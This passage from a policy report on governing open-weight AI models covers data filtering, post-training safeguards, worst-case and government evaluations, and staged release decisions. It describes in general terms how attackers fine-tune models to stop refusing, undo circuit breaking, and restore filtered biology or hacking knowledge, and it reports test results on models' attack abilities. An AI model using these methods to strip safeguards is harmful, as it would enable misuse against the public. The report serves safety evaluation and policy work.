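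Ten thousand steps still takes little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for under $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle. The dataset they used for the attack, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The size of this barrier depends on the subject, since some of the relevant data may already be public.

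Filtering also does little when the model gets the information another way. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well. An application that lets a model search the web could therefore supply what the developer filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without the model, which limits how much the model helps. That argument is weaker if the person can find the papers but cannot understand them.

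OpenAI had much less success with filtering. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After training both models to stop refusing requests, they found no substantial difference on biology tests.

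The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI left half of the material in, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on their topic. A model can learn a fact from the documents that remain, especially if many of them repeat it. Model size may also matter. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. The tests also measured different things. OpenAI's included practical skills such as finding errors in laboratory procedures, which a model might work out from general science, while O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested particular facts. OpenAI also compared two different models instead of training the same one with and without filtering. Its result is good evidence that removing only part of the material on a subject is not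 enough, but weak evidence against removing nearly all of it.

Experiments in 2026 suggest that filtering training data can be more precise, but they don't show that it will stop a determined attacker. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. This did less damage to related subjects such as biology. In their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, it reduced medical ability to the level an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. Removing whole documents reduced it only to the level reached with 1/30 of the compute.

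They also compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Restoring the knowledge took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning data after document filtering as after unlearning, but 13 times as much after word-level removal. O'Brien and colleagues had found a more than tenfold gap between document filtering and their best alternatives, so the advantage of filtering depends on the subject, the model and the method it is compared with.

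Maiwald and colleagues trained models on proteins instead of language, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out proteins from viruses made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and the loss was greater in larger models. But most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, and performance hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80. A regulator would therefore be unwise to treat a developer's claim to have "filtered viral data" as proof that its model cannot help with dangerous viruses.

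Actively suppressing knowledge may work better than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the main training data, then regularly trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as they did when the developer had only filtered the data. The method has not been proven on models as large as those companies now release. An earlier, similar attempt had discouraging results. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding false documents about biological threats often increased a filtered model's score on their tests.

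Filtering works best on precise technical knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It has not reliably prevented toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how well filtering works where dangerous and useful skills overlap, as they do in attacking and defending computer systems. A duty to filter should therefore name the knowledge to be removed and require a test of the result, since a general duty to remove "harmful content" could be expensive and achieve little.

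### Safeguards in finished models

Developers can still add protection after pretraining, which helps against people who lack the skill or patience to remove it, but others can soon remove it. In OpenAI's worst-case testing before the release of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to comply with nearly every unsafe request while keeping its general abilities.

Circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, filled a gap in filtering. It made models worse at using harmful information even when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the answer. But harmless fine-tuning soon undid it, and none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection against several other attacks, so developers have good reason to use both. Anyone who adapts a model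 should retest any safeguard the developer added late in training, whatever the purpose of the adaptation.

Another approach is to train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small group of weights, which the developer can then delete. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run could produce two versions this way, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. This protection would fail if the developer published the complete version.

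### What developers need to document

The developer needs to give later actors at least the following information.

| What to document | Who needs it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Names and versions of the datasets | Hosting platforms, adapters, investigators | Find the models affected when a publisher withdraws a dataset |
| What the filter targeted, how it worked, and how much data it removed | Adapters, evaluation providers | Judge whether new data would restore the missing knowledge |
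| Tests of the filter, including tests after further training | Adapters, evaluation providers | Check the developer's claims and compare methods |
| Safeguards that fine-tuning weakens | Adapters | Retest them and replace any that fail |
| Dangers that return when the model can search or read documents | Application developers | Restrict those tools or add checks |

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most open developers do not share their datasets or training process at all. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading open and closed developers had said about filtering harmful content, and found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss is better than most because it reports an unfavourable result, but it does not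 identify the biology datasets or give the amount of data the reused filters removed. Casper and colleagues say that gaps like these make it hard to explain why filtering succeeds for one model and fails for another.

Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since a complete list of deleted documents would show an attacker what to read. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the documents they had removed, which is a sensible limit. A developer can disclose a filter's purpose, method and test results without releasing the documents it removed.

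### The burden on small publishers

Strict duties could drive nonprofits out of publishing data. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, said LAION opened its dataset partly to keep a few powerful companies from controlling AI. Thiel was also able to find the abuse images because the dataset was open. If organisations are blamed only for datasets they publish, the rules will favour those that don't let outsiders inspect their data. Amazon's million reports suggest that large companies' web data contains similar material, so any duty to screen should apply equally to developers who collect data privately.

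Checking for known illegal images is fairly cheap if somebody else maintains the lists. LAION needed help from child-protection organisations, but did not have to employ people to look at the pictures. It now recommends that all dataset publishers work with such organisations, and suggests a shared scheme to make the lists available to researchers. Governments could fund such a scheme. The companies Thorn has dealt with said they lacked access to technology to detect abuse images at scale, and did not know which models were affected. Hobbyists seem to face the same obstacles, and some doubt that the harm is serious or that the measures work.

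Filtering data for dangerous knowledge costs more than simpler measures such as hash checks. O'Brien and colleagues' filter ran for a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. Maiwald and colleagues assume that such a chip costs $4 an hour, which would put the run at about $11,500. That is trivial for a company that trains large models but a lot for volunteers, and EleutherAI relied on donated computing to develop the filter. It would make sense to ask small publishers for hash checks, source records and a way to report faults, and to leave the filtering to the developers who train on their data.

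There is another reason to leave that filtering to developers. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that anyone who filters public data can influence models without their developers' knowledge. The technique used to remove weapons research could also keep a model from learning about a massacre or a political movement. If publishers remove only what is clearly illegal and disclose any further filtering, each developer can decide for itself what else to remove, and outsiders can compare those decisions.

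## Arranging outside evaluation before release

A developer that tests its own filters and safeguards has a financial interest in the result. An outside evaluator can check those tests. For an open-weight model, the best time to do this is before release, while the developer can still fix the model or withhold it. The evaluator has to test the version people will download and estimate what a skilled person could turn it into by modifying it.

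### Why testing the released version is not enough

Most people will use a model more or less as it comes, so tests of the released version are useful. They can reveal that it gives bad medical advice, for example, but they reveal much less about deliberate misuse. Wallace and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. Testing only the released version would have shown that it refuses reliably, but almost nothing about its ability to answer the questions.

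A released model's score is a lower bound on what someone with bad intentions could get from it, because they can use the model unchanged and may be able to raise its score with more training, a web browser or extra attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability score means little without an account of how hard the testers tried to get the best out of the model. It cites work by METR in which differences in this effort changed the results on some tasks far more than switching model versions did.

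Casper points out in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that evaluators need the weights themselves to test modifications to a model, and that few developers run such tests. Evaluators should try innocent modifications as well as hostile ones, so that people who adapt the model in good faith know which safeguards to retest.

Even a thorough worst-case test can miss something that a cleverer attacker would find. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang wants evaluators to specify in advance the assumed attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. "A small group with $50,000 and six months could not get useful help" is a narrower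 conclusion than "the model is safe", but other people can check it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends a wider margin of safety for open models, with extra precautions starting at a lower level of capability, because no monitoring will catch a mistake after release.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before release, the company asked whether hostile actors could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also asked whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's safety policy defines "High" capability in biology as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

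Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's best training methods to make the model stop refusing requests. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology with a web browser, and another at hacking with a computer terminal.

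For comparison, they used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed model that OpenAI, its developer, had already judged to be below High. Their four main biology tests gave these results.

| Test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about creating biological threats | No clear difference | Worse |
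| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions that depend on practical know-how | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose failures in unpublished laboratory procedures | Clearly better | Worse |

OpenAI ran four more biology tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on the risks of biotechnology. On average the fine-tuned model matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

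The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. It still scored below o3 on professional-level security puzzles, and no model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles with 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, but would risk discovery on a live system.

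OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training. Another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to the biological capabilities available to the public, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

The study probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added beyond other open models, because OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training. But an attacker might get further than OpenAI did, because the training data was limited, the tools were basic, and nobody tried to put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The team also tested a near-final version of the model instead of the one the public received.

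### What METR was able to check

OpenAI asked outsiders to comment on the study's methods. METR (2025) received an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

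OpenAI also did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or about people who might build on such an actor's work. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result, which others then develop further. This omission is serious for an open model because each person who adapts it can start from the previous person's work.

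The review still improved the study. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one partly addressed. METR was particularly concerned about ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI used at the time, so a model's classification as High might depend on this one. METR asked for further checks. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models.

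When METR asked what result would count as High, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain its reasoning. METR could therefore check the measurements but not the standard OpenAI applied to them. The Centre for Future Generations similarly objects that OpenAI judged the release by its own framework without external oversight. METR and SecureBio provided outside scrutiny, but neither had authority over the decision.

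### Matching the tests to the model

Few developers can afford to repeat OpenAI's study for every model, and most models do not need it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing practices, mostly developed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. It proposes four approaches to evaluating open models in proportion to their risks. Only one of the 37 open-weight model families it examined, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, satisfied all four and most satisfied none, so too little relevant testing is a more common fault than too much.

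EU law requires public authorities to act proportionately, and the European Commission's AI Office has held workshops on what this means for AI testing. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) reports that a suitable test must provide enough information about the risk it assesses. Among other things, it should detect meaningful changes in performance and account for how people will access the model. By that standard, a refusal test alone is poor evidence about an open-weight model.

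Evaluators can sensibly start with a cheap comparison between the new model and existing open models. A small translation model with little knowledge of biology or hacking may need only ordinary safety tests and a check on common forms of fine-tuning. A model that might equal the best open models in a dangerous subject needs more testing. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in their biology model came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Evaluators could therefore test a model with these two changes first, and pay for specialised training only if the result is close to a dangerous level.

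AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that when laws exempt cheap models, a developer just over the cost limit may suddenly face uncertain liability under vague standards that come mainly from companies with closed models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any compulsory assessment should include open-weight models, because even their ordinary use carries foreseeable risks. A published schedule that requires more testing in steps as models become more capable would address much of the first concern without exempting powerful open models.

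### Government tests of Chinese models

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, two government bodies tested the model's hacking ability: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

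In one benchmark, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

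In OpenAI's tests a year earlier, no model got through a simulated network unaided. The networks were different, but the contrast suggests that evaluations of open models go out of date quickly. UK AISI and CAISI also noted that their network had no active defenders and that Kimi's hosting arrangements restricted which tests they could run. They did not report testing a fine-tuned version. Their work therefore gave the public an early warning about Kimi's abilities but no estimate of the worst case. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI likewise says that its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro probably underestimated the models slightly, because it did not try to optimise their performance.

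Government evaluators can also correct a developer's claims. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's tests than in DeepSeek's own report, and CAISI put it about eight months behind leading American models. AISI found a gap of about five months on specific hacking tasks. Both figures can be right because CAISI also tested subjects such as mathematics and software development, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks should use AISI's figure.

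Other tests have come too late to affect a release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared three weeks after the weights did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2 after release and found that it refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks. Government officials can also delay the publication of results, even when the evaluator is independent of the developer. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.

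### Setting the terms of an evaluation

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can pick one likely to be lenient, and an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators from an approved list and paying them from a levy on large developers. Public institutes could test models from universities and volunteers, who might otherwise be unable to release them.

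The evaluator should have access to the weights, a version of the model without refusals if the developer has one, and enough information about training to judge what capabilities further training might restore. If the developer is worried about leaks, the evaluator can work on the developer's premises or specify modifications for the developer's staff to carry out. The evaluator should also confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer publishes, or test any differences between them.

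OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, but that was its own choice. An outside evaluator needs at least guaranteed time to test the model before release and the right to raise unresolved concerns with whoever makes the decision. A veto is harder to justify, since an evaluator who knows about the dangers may know little about the benefits. The testing period should have a fixed end so that a slow evaluator can't block a release.

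The published report should describe the assumed attacker, the methods, the results and what the evaluator could not test. Some details should stay private. For example, OpenAI described its hostile training only in general terms and did not release the modified models. Developers can reasonably check a draft for trade secrets and dangerous instructions, but should not control its conclusions. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR delete a reference to differences between the draft and final versions of the study, although METR says its conclusions did not change.

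Whoever makes a material change to a model should arrange new tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a checklist for this. The checklist covers whether anyone has tested a model's safety after training it on AI-generated data, another model's outputs or people's preferences, and whether it has become less safe than the model it came from. A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, as people build better tools for it. No adapter is responsible for that, so the original developer or a public institute should retest widely used models from time to time.

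### What an evaluator should answer for

An evaluator doesn't control what people do with a model, so it should answer for the quality of its own work rather than for every later misuse. A test is negligent if it falls below what a competent evaluator would have done with the same access and time. For example, it would be negligent to let a model look up the answers online, which Wallace and colleagues prevented by blocking a list of websites that contained solutions to their hacking puzzles. It would also be negligent to treat refusals as proof that an open model lacks dangerous knowledge.

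An evaluator can also run a good test and then overstate what it shows. UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment of Kimi K3 preliminary and gave its overall hacking score a wide margin of error, because the score came from a single benchmark. The same results would not have supported a claim that Kimi could not help with serious attacks. Such faults are easier to prove if the evaluator wrote down, before testing, its assumptions and what result it would consider dangerous. METR suggests that developers share their thresholds with the public or outside reviewers in advance.

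Conflicts of interest include payments, shares in the developer, hopes of future work and any right the developer has to edit the report. METR opened its review by disclosing the nondisclosure agreement and also described the passage it had deleted, so readers could decide how much weight to give the review. An evaluator that hides such an arrangement should lose its place on any approved list, even if its results turn out to be correct.

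If an evaluator tests carelessly or exaggerates its conclusions, a regulator could require a correction or suspend the evaluator, and courts could award damages to people who reasonably relied on the report. Unlimited liability would be unwise, because it would drive away small nonprofits and encourage other evaluators to write reports too cautious to be useful. The developer must also remain responsible for its decision to release the model. Otherwise it could withhold the weights from an evaluator and later blame the evaluator for missing a danger that only the weights would have revealed.

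### Reporting flaws after release

Many flaws will emerge only after release, when far more people can examine the model. Someone who has downloaded it can keep testing even if the results embarrass the developer, whereas a company that offers a closed model can suspend a critic's account.

Researchers may still face legal trouble. A licence may forbid the misuse they have to imitate, and tests on someone else's hosted service may break anti-hacking laws. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover research into problems such as bias or bad medical advice.

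Companies can offer more protection through a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated rules. A developer can write one into its licence, and a company that hosts the model can add one to its terms of service. The rules might require researchers to avoid private data, do no damage and report what they find. Only governments can protect researchers from prosecution, or from lawsuits by companies that have not made such a promise. Some tests, such as those involving sexual images of children, need specific legal authorisation.

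A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing. With an open-weight model, no fix will reach every copy, but a short delay can still give application developers time to add a filter. If the flaw is a dangerous capability, the details should go to a government institute and stay out of the public report.

A useful report states the exact version of the model, any modifications or tools used, and how often the fault occurs. The researcher should also check whether a fault in a derivative model exists in the original, since many other products may then share it. The original developer can pass the warning to hosting platforms and anyone it knows has adapted the model. Some companies, as Zhang notes, pay outsiders who find vulnerabilities, but many models come from volunteers who may have stopped maintaining them. If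 nobody replies by a fixed deadline, the researcher should be able to take the report to the hosting platform or a public body.

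## Deciding how openly to release, and who decides

After testing, someone has to decide what to publish. A developer can release some parts of a model and withhold others, and can give different people different kinds of access. It can reverse some of these choices later, but it cannot take back the weights once they are published.

### Openness as several decisions

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides what a developer can release into the model itself, material for studying its risks, and material for reproducing it. Training data, documentation and evaluation results mainly help outsiders study the risks, while training code and settings help them reproduce the model. A company can publish thorough test results while keeping its weights private, or publish the weights and say almost nothing about its tests.

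| Component | Who decides | What it lets other people do | Can the decision be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model developer; adapters for their own versions | Run, change and copy the model | No |
| Training data | Data providers for each dataset; the developer for the final mixture | Look for illegal, private or biased material | Partly, because the publisher can correct the dataset but not old copies |
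| Training code | The model developer | Repeat the training or reuse the method | No |
| Evaluation results | The developer; outside evaluators if their contracts allow it | Judge the risks and plan further tests | No, but there is seldom a reason to |
| Licence | The developer; adapters for their own versions, within the original terms | Learn which uses the rights holder permits | Usually only for later versions |
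| Hosted access | The developer; once the weights are public, any company able to run them | Use the model without owning the hardware | Yes, by each company for its own service |

A developer's decision to publish its model's weights can undo its earlier decision to offer the model only through a filtered chatbot, because a rival can then run the same model without the filter.

Solaiman also places releases on a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's website, API access, downloadable, and fully open (every component is released). More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit but harder for the developer to control.

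Staged release doesn't fit neatly on this scale because it is a way of moving between the other levels. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022, first offering Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman accepts that a developer can't fully stop approved recipients from passing weights on, but still considers an approval process a useful barrier.

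### Availability and practical access

Publishing the weights makes a model available, but people still need the means to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that debates about release have neglected this need. It divides practical access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (the skill and software needed to run the model) and utility (for example, whether the model works in the user's language).

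In early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision required at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. At roughly $25,000 each, these cost about $200,000, before servers and electricity. The chips for DeepSeek v3 cost about $256,000. People could rent hardware instead, but they still needed to know how to set up the model. Anyone with a web browser could use GPT-4, whose weights were private. The closed model was therefore far more accessible to people with little money or skill, including those with bad intentions.

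High costs are a poor long-term safeguard. They may exclude a university laboratory while hardly affecting a wealthy criminal group, and they fall quickly. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the leading models from a year earlier or less. Other people also compress large models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, in August 2026, and the model's Hugging Face page soon listed 37 compressed versions.

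The developer decides whether to release a model's weights, but cloud companies, hosting platforms and those who adapt the model largely determine how many people can use it. Developers should assume that someone will soon compress a large model or offer it cheaply online, so its size will not keep amateurs from using it for long.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models. It takes its limits from an earlier framework for advanced AI in general. "Red lines" are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines" are early warnings. Developers estimate how close a release would come to these lines by considering four dimensions of risk.

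The first is the deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and who will oversee it. The developer of a closed model can predict much of this, but an open-weight model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private project that nobody monitors.

The term "threat source" covers anyone or anything that might trigger harm, including accidents. The framework distinguishes between ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. Publishing the weights gives the model to all of them at once. A professional team can then remove the safeguards and upload the modified model for people who could not have removed them themselves.

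Enabling capability is what the model could help someone do. For an open model, this means the most that a well-resourced actor could do with it after fine-tuning.

The last dimension is societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Faster software repairs and checks on synthetic DNA orders both improve it. A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb, so a model too dangerous to publish this year could be acceptable later.

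The framework relies on an overall judgement rather than a formula for combining the dimensions. It also refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a public download is available to every society at once. A country with good cyber defences could approve a release that does serious damage in a country without them.

These dimensions explain why an open model should face a lower capability threshold than a closed one. Suppose a company's filters and account bans stop nine out of ten attempts to misuse its model. If it publishes the weights and people make the same number of attempts without those controls, ten times as many could succeed, even though the model is no more capable. The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be. It allows the threshold to be raised later if outside researchers, helped by access to the weights, find flaws and build defences.

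The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that someone has maliciously modified. The developer can publish the weights, with documentation and ways to receive reports of problems.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards. The developer can stage the release, limit access to approved researchers or purposes, or offer the model through an API while it considers publishing the weights.
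- **Red:** The model crosses a red line, and the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a model enters this zone after publication, other people have to limit the damage because the developer can't recall it.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open models. Identity checks and filters can make a closed model's risk tolerable, but publishing the weights removes them. A yellow-zone model should therefore become fully open only when there is evidence that it now meets the green-zone standard.

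Z.ai publishes open-weight models, so it helped write a standard for judging its own releases. It has a financial interest in a standard that permits those releases, though its support for lower thresholds runs against that interest. The framework mainly lets developers choose the zone. It recommends outside audits for models that exceed the best closed ones, but a model may exceed them on one test and not on another, as GLM-5.3 did.

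### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. The company started from the same base as GLM-5.2 and trained it further, partly by having it practise finding security flaws. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards.

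Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that a select group of launch partners would get access to GLM-5.3 first, and that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. But ordinary customers did not have to wait for the partners to finish. *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that by August 17, subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan and users of its ZCode programming tool could use the model, though there was no public API. An API followed, and DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed its prices before the model's weights were out. By then Z.ai had published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash. The full model's weights appeared on August 25, three days earlier than expected, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

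Most of the evidence that Z.ai published before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 was about what the model could do. Z.ai compared it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations because its cybersecurity safeguards are off.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find and confirm security flaws in code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
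| ExploitBench | Develop attacks using known flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Complete as many attack-development tasks as possible out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

These scores were a good reason to delay releasing the weights, but they could not show that publication had become safe. The model card gives no refusal rates, no results for a maliciously fine-tuned version and no findings from the security partners. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework states that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but its only source is Z.ai's August 14 announcement, which described a plan. Z.ai may have tested the model carefully in private, but outsiders could not check whether GLM-5.3 met the green-zone standard.

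The delay still had some value because it gave security partners eleven days to look for flaws in important software before everyone received the weights. Z.ai's GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws by the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. But eleven days is short compared with the weeks, months or even years that Solaiman says substantial research on social harms can take. The restrictions were also temporary. Once the weights were published, Z.ai's programme for verified users no longer limited anyone who could run them, and the company acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model.

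Later evidence made the decision look riskier. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The finding soon outdated the reassurance in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which had suggested in August that fears about open models might be exaggerated, since Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice in government tests.

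Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), a delay about as long as Z.ai's. A delay alone is not a safety review, and staging a release is useful only if the developer might stop between steps and has said what would make it stop.

### Marginal risk and the gap with closed models

The gap between open and closed models helps show what a release adds. Estimates of this gap for 2026 vary because they cover different skills, models and dates.

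| Source | Open-weight model | What it measured | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Average of the best since January | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
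| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days |

AISI had measured a hacking gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed. This doesn't mean it will keep narrowing. Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's July range, and the two groups use different tests. Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

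These figures compare open models only with closed ones. To see what publishing the weights adds, a developer also has to compare the model with earlier open ones. GLM-5.3 added a lot by that measure, raising the best ExploitBench score among the open models in Z.ai's comparison by 22 points from Kimi K3's 32.2%.

A low price can also make a model riskier, even when its test scores do not. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could afford to run it many more times.

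The American company Thinking Machines Lab relied on marginal risk when it published the weights of its Inkling models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) reports internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a study of versions trained to comply with harmful requests. None suggested that Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to use.

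This reasoning is flawed because each release changes the baseline for the next. The best open model in Z.ai's ExploitBench comparison scored 24.4% in June and 54.4% in August. If another company now publishes a model that scores 56%, it can truthfully say it has added less than two points, even though the score is more than double the best one from June. A long series of small increases can look harmless in the same way.

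Marginal risk is still useful for deciding whether to withhold a near-copy of a public model, because withholding it would prevent little harm and deny people its benefits. But it can't be the only test. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework asks developers to review periodically whether the overall trend has changed what is safe to release. A regulator could do this by comparing every new model with what was public on a fixed date, and changing the date only after checking that defences have improved.

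### Who should make the decision

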